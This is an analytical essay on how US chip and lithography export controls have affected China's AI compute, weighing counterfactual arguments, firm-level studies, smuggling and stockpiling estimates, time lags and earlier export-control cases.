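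Miller says the controls have "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models. Benchmarks showed Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched. He thinks a shortage of chips may have made it harder to serve models to many users, since DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model. But he is cautious about this too, because media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused. He says the controls may have caused some of that waste by convincing state-owned firms that they ought to own AI chips, but he calls the evidence for this weak.

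Miller finds that the controls had a large effect on AI infrastructure outside China, because Huawei had too few chips to equip data centres there. The only deal he found, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, did not go ahead after the government retracted the announcement.

For chipmaking, he properly considers what would have happened without the controls, but for models he mostly does not. Chinese models nearly matched American ones in 2025, so the controls did not stop China from building good models. But this does not show how good those models would have been with several times as many chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. "Not really" therefore answers whether China fell far behind, but not whether it would have been further ahead without the controls.

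The starting point of his counterfactual requires little rewriting of history. ASML had a buyer and, until the end of June 2019, a licence, so the only change is that the Dutch government does what it had already agreed to do. Levy thinks a counterfactual is better if the imagined event was likely beforehand, as this one was.

The rest of this scenario is less certain because it requires a much bigger change than one licence. To go from one machine to second place in the world, SMIC would need years of further deliveries, so Washington would have to stop trying to block them. It would also have to drop the October 2022 rule or at least exempt SMIC from it.

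Customers also pose a cotenability problem. Huawei had TSMC make its best chips until American rules stopped it in 2020. Without any controls, Huawei would presumably still do so, and Chinese cloud companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, so it is unclear who would have given SMIC enough orders to overtake Samsung. Miller would presumably answer that the Chinese state could have subsidised SMIC or pressed companies to use it. His scenario, in which SMIC overtakes Samsung, fits better into a history in which Washington restricted chips but not chipmaking machines, because Chinese firms would then have needed SMIC's chips and SMIC would have been able to make them.

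Miller's scenario rests on a general claim that Chinese fabs do well once they have the right machines. TSMC and SMIC both made their first 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines, but SMIC did so about three or four years later. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and still trail TSMC. Machines were necessary for second place but clearly not enough, so Miller's scenario looks like a possible result of unrestricted sales, and perhaps an optimistic one for China.

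### A China that kept buying abroad

Ansgar Baums makes the opposing case in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). China set up a national chip fund in 2014, which raised roughly $20 billion, and added another $32 billion in 2019. Much of the money went on corruption, and the early results were unimpressive, which Baums blames on a lack of willing customers. Foreign chips and machines were better and cheaper, and Chinese technology companies that wanted to compete abroad did not want to rely on second-rate local suppliers. The controls took away the choice to buy foreign. Baums quotes a Chinese blogger, Boss Dai, who thought the blockade had let market forces do what state planning could not, because companies such as SMIC and Huawei had previously paid little attention to small Chinese toolmakers.

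On this account, without controls China would have kept buying foreign goods and had less reason to develop its own. Baums also credits the controls with making China's leaders impatient enough to crack down on corruption in the industry. But the investigations he mentions began in the summer of 2022, before the main rule came out that October, which weakens his claim, at least for that rule.

The main evidence against him is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. CSIS traces the aim to a 2006 science plan. A 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" programme set targets that included Chinese-made immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China's national fund also invested in AMEC, a leading toolmaker, in 2015. CSIS also cites the $1.3 billion in state support that Naura, another toolmaker, received in 2021, but this is weaker evidence because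 Washington had already acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC.

CSIS argues that if America began selling nuclear submarines to China, Beijing would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not make America safer. But only governments buy submarines, whereas thousands of companies buy chips and chipmaking machines, and they have their own reasons to prefer whatever works best at the lowest price. The plans of 2006 and 2015 show what the Chinese state wanted. Baums's evidence is about what Chinese companies were willing to do, which the controls do seem to have changed.

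CSIS provides good evidence of this. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American goods from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time, and formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC yet, but its managers were reacting to what had happened to other companies. CSIS concludes that the controls made Chinese companies want Chinese equipment more, but notes that wanting it is different from being able to make it. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese chipmakers plan factories and fix production problems, and sometimes did research for them under contract. Without the controls, that help would have continued.

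The YMTC case also matters for choosing when the imagined history should diverge from the real one. If it diverges only in October 2022, the fear already exists and Chinese firms are already looking for local suppliers. Critics who say that the controls alerted China to its dependence on foreign suppliers need a history that diverges in 2018, before the ZTE case. They must also assume that no later event would have had the same effect during seven more years of worsening relations.

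In both Miller's and Baums's accounts of a world without the controls, China has more compute today, either because SMIC makes the chips or because Chinese firms import them. Baums also concedes that the controls might give America a temporary advantage. They disagree about whether, later on, foreign sales would have left China dependent or Chinese-made machines would have made it stronger.

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, suggest handling such disputes by putting probabilities on each camp's beliefs. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted views of China into four schools, and estimated how likely each school would consider each of five possible futures. Then they imagined four changes to the past and estimated again, which gave 80 new forecasts. The supposed turning points made little difference. For example, supposing that America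 had pressed Taiwan more consistently to strengthen its defences lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent, even for the school that worried most about China. This method can show whether a disagreement about the past affects a forecast, but not what would have happened, because the figures are the researchers' estimates of what experts believe.

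For the chip controls, a reader could do something similar with invented numbers. Suppose that by some future year the controls leave China with 30 fewer units of compute if Miller is right and 15 more if Baums is right. With probability p for Miller's account, the expected effect is

−30p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 45p,

which is negative whenever p is above one third. Someone who finds Baums somewhat more convincing could still expect the controls to hold China back. The real difficulty is that nobody knows the 30 and the 15.

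### What company accounts can show

Statistical studies use Fearon's other method, comparing real firms. The most detailed one on the Chinese side is *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), by three researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. It studies companies that BIS had put on the Entity List, using their accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database. Of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, 660 matched a company with some financial data, and 149 had enough years of data to use.

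The researchers used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a listed firm's revenue after listing and subtracts the change over the same years in firms that BIS had not listed, or had not listed yet. If revenue in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the remainder is the effect of the listing. They weighted the unlisted firms so that as a group they resembled the listed ones before the listing. They also ran a second version that repeatedly paired each listed firm with a similar firm in its own industry, chosen partly at random, and averaged the results. Both versions found an effect in the same direction.

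| Outcome | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit and solvency | No statistically significant change |

The effect grew over time. Revenue was 35 per cent lower after one year and 82 per cent lower after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. Listed firms shrank, but those in the sample did not look close to bankruptcy.

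These effects are very large, but there are reasons for caution. The sample covers about an eighth of the listed firms and includes only those that reported at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that collapsed quickly are missing. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed firms had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, which does happen, as Huawei's shell company shows. A firm that shifted its sales this way would report a collapse in sales even if the group's business continued.

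A smaller firm does not necessarily do less research. Albertson and colleagues cite several recent papers that found more patents and higher research spending at Chinese firms after they were listed. They also summarise a study of a 2007 American rule on exports with Chinese military uses, which found that exposed firms raised their research spending by roughly half. A listed firm may well lose half its revenue and also try harder to replace American parts. But patents and research budgets measure effort and do not show that the replacements worked.

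*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the average loss as $857 million, which implies roughly 150 suppliers. Their profitability and employment also fell. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the study, found that American suppliers were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover.

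Albertson and colleagues report that the study also found that the Chinese customers replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. This supports Baums on substitution. It is hard to reconcile with a 58 per cent fall in revenue, unless the new parts were worse or more expensive, or the two samples differ a lot.

Journalists and commentators drew much broader conclusions. bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) treated the Federal Reserve study as evidence that the whole policy had failed. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cited it alongside work on Chinese innovation and suggested that the controls were backfiring. Crosignani and colleagues did measure a cost to American suppliers, which they call "collateral damage" to the firms whose technology the government wants to protect. But the controls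 could have imposed that cost whether or not they slowed China.

### From firms to a country

A study that compares firms can misjudge the effect on the country, even if all its data are correct. Suppose two Chinese firms each sell 100 units, BIS lists one of them, and customers move 30 units of orders to the other. The listed firm's sales fall to 70 and the other's rise to 130, so China's total sales do not change. A difference-in-differences study would compare the two changes and report an effect of −60 units, twice what the listed firm lost. This error is small if the orders are spread over thousands of comparison firms, but larger if researchers compare the listed firm with its close rivals, which are the most likely to pick up its orders.

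*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes methods that treat unobserved outcomes, such as what a listed firm would have earned without the policy, as missing data and estimate them from firms and years without the policy. This works only if one firm's treatment does not affect the others and no firm reacts in advance. Both conditions are doubtful for the chip controls. YMTC started replacing American suppliers years before BIS listed it, and Chinese fabs bought machines early because they expected new rules.

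The effect of the October 2022 rule is also hard to estimate because the rule applied to all of China, leaving no Chinese fabs outside it for comparison. Albertson and colleagues say their results do not cover such product-based controls.

Sales can also shift between countries. CSIS found that the Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, despite the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found among suppliers. Chinese firms were buying ahead of future controls and spending more on equipment for older chips. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told investors that his company forecasts world demand for wafers and is not very concerned with where the factories are. If he is right, Taiwan or America often buys the machines that China cannot. The same may be true of AI chips when supply is short, since each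 chip Nvidia sells in China is then one it cannot sell in America. In that case the controls would raise America's compute as well as lower China's, and a study of Chinese firms would miss the American gain.

### Solar panels, electric cars and older chips

Free trade did not keep China dependent on foreign suppliers in solar panels or electric cars, which CSIS cites as industries that grew without export controls. This is a problem for Baums's claim that buying abroad would have kept China's chip industry weak. Solar is the closer parallel, because making solar cells requires equipment similar to that for silicon wafers, and Naura makes machines for both the solar and chip industries. America placed no controls on solar equipment, and China now dominates the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them. Local suppliers provide more than 95 per cent of the parts in Tesla's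 Shanghai factory, according to a Chinese state-run newspaper.

But solar cells are much simpler to make than advanced chips. CSIS considers the complexity of chipmaking equipment the biggest difference between the two industries, ahead of the controls. It cites a September 2024 analysis by the broker Bernstein, which expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and making chips but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that complexity predicts Chinese progress better than controls do. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Washington chose to restrict the things China found hardest to make, so we would expect slow progress in those areas with or without the controls. Balke and Pearl warn that because governments set policies in response to events, past data mix the effect of a policy with the reasons for it.

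Older chips make a better comparison because they involve many of the same companies, the same state and similar machines, and the controls mostly left them alone. Miller notes that China's entry into this market reduced others' expected profits and discouraged Western investment, as he thinks would have happened with advanced chips without the controls. CSIS reports that toolmakers sell equipment for older chips largely to China because many foreign firms fear Chinese overcapacity and hold back. This is the best real-world support for Miller's counterfactual, since it shows that Chinese firms build on a very large scale when they have access to the machines.

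Even so, the controls affected older chips indirectly. CSIS thinks that Chinese firms turned to older chips partly because they could no longer compete to make the most advanced ones, so some of the money and machines in those fabs might otherwise have gone into 5-nanometre production. China's share of older chips might have been smaller without the controls. Yields matter less for older chips, because the processes are mature and foreign suppliers can teach them. A Chinese firm that makes 28-nanometre chips cheaply has shown that it can build factories and fill them with orders, but not that it could have run an EUV process at a good yield, which Miller's claim of second place depends on.

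## How effects arrive late and can reverse

Blocking the sale of a lithography machine to China has no immediate effect on Chinese AI. Later, a fab has less capacity than it planned and makes fewer advanced chips. Data centres then have fewer chips, developers train fewer or weaker models, and China gets less of whatever advantage those models bring. Each step takes months or years, which gives Chinese firms time to find other supplies.

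### How long each step takes

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that policies on chip factories would come too late to matter if AI advanced quickly. The most detailed estimates come from the replies to this post. Erich Grunewald answered that controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines work at different speeds. His replies persuaded the post's author that export controls probably do matter.

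He estimated that a ban on AI chips affects AI systems within one to two years. Buyers take 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and developers take another 6 to 18 months to build and train a model on them. The total is 12 to 30 months, slightly more than his round figure. The effect on running existing models comes sooner. For chipmaking machines, he expected controls adopted in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI systems one to two years later, around 2030. He thought the delays for high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fell in between.

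These are one person's estimates in a comment thread, but the history of lithography roughly supports them. The licence for China's first EUV machine lapsed in 2019, and Grunewald thinks it was apparent by 2023 that the lack of EUV machines was limiting SMIC. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML brought out the NXT:1980Di, a DUV immersion machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, in 2015, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018. So the world's best chipmaker took three years to go from the machine's release to production. A country that has to develop the machine first waits much longer, since AI Futures Project counts 12 to 14 years between ASML's EUV demonstration machines and the first commercial 5-nanometre chips.

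| Step | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and installing AI chips | 6–12 months | Grunewald |
| Building and training a model | 6–18 months | Grunewald |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years in Taiwan, 4–5 in Arizona | Grunewald and the post's author |
| Refused machine to lower chip output | About 3–4 years | Grunewald's forecast and the EUV ban |
| Lower chip output to weaker AI systems | 1–2 years | Grunewald |
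| Weaker AI systems to national disadvantage | No estimate | |

Nobody in the exchange quantified the last step. The post's author expected AI to spread everywhere long before differences in economic growth gave any country a decisive advantage. Another participant replied that a ten-to-one lead in compute would give America ten times as many AI agents, even if the models were equally good. Who is right depends largely on when very capable AI arrives.

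The two steps for machines add up to four to six years between a refused sale and weaker AI systems. On that estimate, the effects of the October 2022 equipment rules would begin to show in Chinese AI between late 2026 and late 2028. If the MATCH Act became law this month, its effects would begin to show after 2030. The effects of the 2022 chip bans should have shown by 2024. Chinese models today therefore reflect the chip rules and the EUV ban, but very little of the other machine rules.

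CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, after the controls began. Most of that fall must have had other causes, such as weak world demand for phones and computers, because the October rule applied for less than three months of that year and a fab does not immediately lose output when it cannot buy another machine.

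Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine also has a longer effect than blocking the sale of a chip, because China loses the machine's output in every year it would have run. The Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants a full ban on immersion machines, estimates that one NXT:1980i could support the production of more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year in a fab that has all the other equipment. The estimate appears in *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. At that rate, the 89 such machines that CTS thinks Chinese firms imported in 2025 could support almost nine million chips a year. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025.

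So machines were probably not Huawei's main constraint. Many immersion machines make memory or older chips, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. Blocking the sale of one more machine would change little until those other shortages eased, so the lag could be longer than the table suggests.

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese chipmakers bought machines while they still could, and their share of ASML's machine sales reached 41 per cent in 2024. It fell to 33 per cent in 2025, then to 19 and 14 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. It rose to 23 per cent in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

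CTS counts 343 immersion machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported between 2012 and early 2026. About 90 arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a cost of more than $13 billion. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and includes any machines since retired or re-exported. Tom's Hardware warns that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. The figures are at least possible, since ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, which would put China's share at about 70 and 68 per cent. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also found that most of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024.

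The Dutch licence rule of 2023 covered only the NXT:2000i and better machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended it to the NXT:1980i, the model Chinese fabs mostly buy, but officials can still approve individual sales. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) calls the time between the American rule of 2022 and the Dutch rule of 2024 a two-year window for stockpiling. But if the CTS figures are right, Chinese purchases hardly fell in the year after the window closed, so the Dutch must have approved many of them.

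ASML gives a different reason for the surge. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, the company says it had "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and was working through their old orders. This probably explains some of the deliveries in 2023 and 2024, but it is less convincing for 2025, when China was still taking about two-thirds of all immersion machines.

Machines from the old backlog would have reached China without the controls, so they aren't an effect of the controls. But machines that a fab bought early out of fear of the next rule arrive sooner than they would have without controls. The threat of a rule can therefore leave China with more machines for a year or two than it would otherwise have had. The effect turns negative only when the fabs would have wanted new machines and can no longer get them.

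ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028. China might receive fewer machines in those years even if Congress did nothing, and a new ban would then have a smaller effect than China's 2025 purchases suggest.

### Chips through intermediaries

Chips also reached China through companies that hid the real buyer. In the largest known case, a shell company obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an early account of such schemes, called the volume fairly low compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. But the American Enterprise Institute found that most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 came from TSMC wafers it had stockpiled before American sanctions stopped the supply. The institute expects that stockpile to run out during 2026, when Huawei plans to use 1.6 million chips, mostly from SMIC. The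 effect of cutting Huawei off from TSMC therefore comes well after the cutoff, and Huawei's 2025 sales are a poor guide to how many chips China could make.

Smuggled Nvidia chips are harder to count. The research group Epoch AI added up missing or diverted chips from indictments and press investigations and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

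Estimates of China's total compute differ partly because they count different things:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips. The median smuggling estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's compute, so including it would give roughly 8 per cent.
- In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, from October 2026, Aqib Zakaria puts China's own chips at about one million H100-equivalents and America's compute at more than thirty million. Chinese firms can also rent almost another million in places such as Thailand and Malaysia.
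- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million that includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A separate estimate based on the computing work that Chinese firms do came to 2.8 million. The author of the second estimate warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Counting only legal purchases and Chinese-made chips overstates what the controls achieved, because China also trains models on smuggled and rented chips. Even by the highest of these counts, America has about ten times China's compute.

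### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

There has been a lot of domestic substitution, the replacement of restricted foreign products with Chinese ones, in chipmaking tools in general. Hindustan Times cites a Bernstein estimate that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CSIS gives 10 to 15 per cent before the controls and 35 per cent in 2025, above the 30 per cent target in "Made in China 2025".

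Bernstein's estimate of a quarter and CSIS's 35 per cent may differ because of how they were counted. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade paper ETNews, reports both measures from one Chinese research firm. Chinese tools make up about 23 per cent of sales by value and 35 per cent of installed machines. The share by value is presumably lower because Chinese tools are cheaper.

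CSIS credits the controls with most of this change and gives much the same reason as Baums, that Chinese fabs had shown little interest in local tools while they could buy foreign ones. A former employee of Naura told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the restrictions of 2023 left them no choice. The article, which SoylentNews reposted, also reports an unpublished rule that at least half of the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese. Beijing imposed that rule itself, but enforcing it would have been much harder while fabs could freely buy foreign equipment.

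Chinese toolmakers are growing fast but not very profitably. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed firms increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. Gross margins mostly did not improve, and the two largest jumps in profit owed a lot to items unrelated to selling equipment.

The growth is also very uneven across types of tools. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, measured Chinese firms' shares of the world market in 2025:

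| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* gives a much higher domestic share for lithography, about 18 per cent. This can't be a share of sales by value. China took about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, so local firms with 18 per cent of the Chinese market would have had several per cent of the world market. The figure may count simple machines for older chips, or measure something else.

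Better Chinese etching machines make the controls on etching tools less useful, but they do not make up for missing lithography machines, because a fab needs every kind of tool. The share of Chinese tools in Chinese fabs can therefore double without much change in the number of advanced chips. The biggest remaining question is when China will have good lithography machines of its own.

### The crossing date

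The effect of the controls on China is its output with them minus what its output would have been without them. This effect is negative at first, but it becomes positive if substitution later makes China's industry larger than it would otherwise have been. The crossing date, if there is one, is when the effect becomes positive.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose that without controls China's yearly output of AI compute starts at 100 units and grows by 20 per cent a year. With controls it starts at only 30 but grows by 40 per cent a year, because fabs and toolmakers are working hard to replace foreign goods. After t years:

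output without controls = 100 × 1.2^t
output with controls = 30 × 1.4^t

The two are equal when

t = ln(100/30) / ln(1.4/1.2) ≈ 7.8 years.

| Year | Output without controls | Output with controls | Effect on yearly output | Effect on total output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | −70 | 0 |
| 4 | 207 | 115 | −92 | −335 |
| 8 | 430 | 443 | +13 | −583 |
| 11 | 743 | 1,215 | +472 | About 0 |
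| 15 | 1,541 | 4,667 | +3,126 | +5,880 |

China's yearly output with the controls overtakes what it would have been without them after about 7.8 years, but by then China has made almost 600 fewer units in total. Total output, counted continuously from the start, catches up only after about 11 years. Neither yearly nor total output exactly measures the compute China can use, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If every chip lasted five years, the stock of usable chips would catch up after about 9.8 years.

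The gap in yearly output is widest just before the fourth year, at 92 units, though by then China's output has risen from 30 per cent of what it would have been without the controls to more than 55 per cent. An official who watched only the gap until then would think the controls were working better every year and would see no sign of the crossing four years later.

The result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If output with controls grows by 30 per cent a year instead of 40, yearly output overtakes output without controls after about 15 years, and total output does so after about 19. Sales at China's listed toolmakers grew by about 14 to 49 per cent this year, but we cannot use those figures to choose a rate, because the range includes all three rates in the example and sales are not a measure of compute.

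Chinese output under the controls may also never catch up with what it would have been without them, because growth could slow once Chinese firms had replaced everything that was easy to replace. Suppose that output with controls grows by 40 per cent a year for six years and by 20 per cent a year after that. It reaches 226 units in the sixth year, against 299 without controls, and then stays at about three-quarters of the level without controls because both now grow at the same rate. For the controls to backfire, the fast growth has to last until China passes the level it would have reached by buying abroad.

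CSIS concludes that any short-term advantage from the controls "may be just that", which in effect predicts a reversal without giving a date. Nick Brown, who wrote the CTS report with Saif Khan, tells ChinaTalk that China could approach or reach parity with America in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing immersion machines at the present rate. He thinks a ban would preserve America's advantage into the 2030s. His forecast does not strictly contradict that of CSIS, since a lead that lasts into the 2030s could still be followed by a reversal.

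The date when the effect of the controls reverses also depends on the outcome measured. The controls have probably already increased sales of Chinese-made tools, as YMTC's search for local suppliers suggests. Their effect on China's compute is almost certainly still negative, unless most of the compute China lost to the chip bans would have sat idle.

The effects of a ban on servicing might reverse especially quickly. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, so a servicing ban could reduce output within a year, much sooner than a ban on new machines. In *Lithography War*, lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography veteran, asks what would happen to the roughly 350 machines in China if ASML had to abandon them. lithos_graphein told the Hindustan Times that they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna,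 a Chinese lithography firm. The firm could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and mine their data.

Chinese fabs are already preparing by using outside engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. A rule could plausibly hurt China first and help it later in this way. But an engineer who can repair a machine cannot necessarily build one, and nobody has shown how much output would fall in the meantime.

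### Early measurements in place of late results

Because the final result is years away, people look for a leading indicator, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Economists and statisticians have worked out when this is valid. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed for experiments whose long-term results take too long to observe.

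Researchers first take older data that contain both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. They then run an experiment, record only the short-term measurements, and put them into the formula. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average prediction for the untreated group.

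*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the three conditions that make this valid:

1. **A fair comparison.** Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and the results.
2. **Surrogacy.** Once the short-term measurements and the subjects' background are known, the treatment itself gives no further information about the long-term outcome.
3. **Comparability.** The short-term measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older data.

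Surrogacy is the hardest of the three to satisfy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides it into two requirements. The whole effect of the treatment must pass through the short-term measurements, and no hidden cause may influence both the short-term and the long-term results. If either fails, the predicted long-term effect can have the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a website change might increase use this week but cause more people to leave for good.

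Technology companies often face this problem because they run experiments for about a week but want to know the effect over a much longer period. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of their methods, describes a shortcut that practitioners call an autosurrogate. They take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect on the same metric. Much commentary on the chip controls is even looser. A writer might see a 7-nanometre phone chip and conclude that the controls on Chinese AI have failed, without giving any conversion factor.

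A phone launch fails the surrogacy condition because the controls affect Chinese AI in several ways that don't show up in a phone launch. They limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and phone chips don't. They limit how many chipmaking machines SMIC has, and making enough chips for a phone launch takes far fewer machines than making enough for large data centres. They also limit yields, which matter much more for large AI chips than for phone chips. Huawei could launch the same phone on the same day whether China had plenty of high-bandwidth memory or almost none, but China's AI compute two years later would be very different in the two cases.

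The simplest textbook model of yield explains the problem with size. If defects land on a wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Take an invented process with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 82 per cent, and an AI chip of 6 square centimetres has a yield of 30 per cent. If the number of defects doubles, the phone chip still manages 67 per cent while the AI chip drops to 9. Real designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and still sell it, so the true difference is smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

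In *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights concludes that SMIC can make a production-quality phone chip with its newest process, N+3, but expects yields to be too low for data-centre AI chips to be viable. It adds that China might continue with the process out of national pride even if it makes no commercial sense. This is another weakness of phone launches as an indicator, since Huawei decides when to launch a phone and how much money to lose on it, and knows that people in Washington are watching.

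The size in a chip's name is also a poor guide to later compute, because it doesn't measure how many working chips a fab makes or what they cost. A new generation has usually led to large volumes at TSMC and Samsung, but both companies moved to EUV machines as their chips shrank. SMIC could not, so their experience is not a reliable basis for predicting SMIC's output. Chinese subsidies also pay for both impressive launches and later compute, so someone who saw the two rise together might credit the launch with an increase that the money caused.

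Adding measurements helps because together they capture more of the ways the controls work. For Chinese compute, useful ones would be the number of working large chips SMIC makes each month, the output of high-bandwidth memory, the number of working immersion machines, and estimates of smuggled and rented chips. Most of these are hard for outsiders to observe, which is probably one reason phones get so much attention.

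Even good measurements of this kind would mostly show the early part of the effect. Companies can spend years learning and changing suppliers before substitution adds much compute. In the invented example, an index based only on yearly output would show the largest loss of the whole period in year four, when the growth that later reverses it was already under way. Detecting that growth would also require measuring how quickly Chinese tools are improving on the steps where China is weakest. A test machine in a laboratory is poor evidence of such improvement, given how long ASML took to get from demonstration machines to commercial production. Regular commercial use in an advanced fab would be much better evidence, but it would come later.

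## Earlier export controls and how their verdicts changed

Nobody can yet observe the long-term effects of the chip controls, but some older export controls go back far enough that people have changed their minds about them. Four such cases are CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc; the US refusal in 2015 to let Intel supply a Chinese supercomputer; the strict US rules on satellite exports from 1999 to 2014; and the US campaign in the early 1990s against a Russian sale of rocket technology to India.

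| Control | Aim | Verdict soon after | Later verdict | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc | It helped, but by the 1980s it leaked so badly that the Soviets were catching up | The Soviets stayed behind, mainly because of their own economy | Attention moved from what the Soviets obtained to what they did with it |
| Intel chips for Tianhe-2, 2015 | Keep American processors out of nuclear weapons work | It backfired within 14 months | It delayed one machine and did not cause the other | The dates of China's own chip projects |
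| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Keep American know-how out of Chinese missiles | Necessary, in the view of Congress | Too broad, and costly to American firms | Lost sales and a government review |
| Rocket technology for India, 1992–1993 | Stop missile technology from spreading | A win for arms control | It delayed India's space rockets but not its missiles | India's missile tests and its own engine |

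### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO, and they worked by informal agreement rather than by treaty. The economist Philip Hanson describes the procedure in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*. Members' firms could not sell anything on the weapons and nuclear lists to communist countries. A third list covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Delegates reviewed proposed sales of these case by case, about 100 a week in 1985. The British version of the dual-use list that year filled 62 closely printed pages, about 40 of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications.

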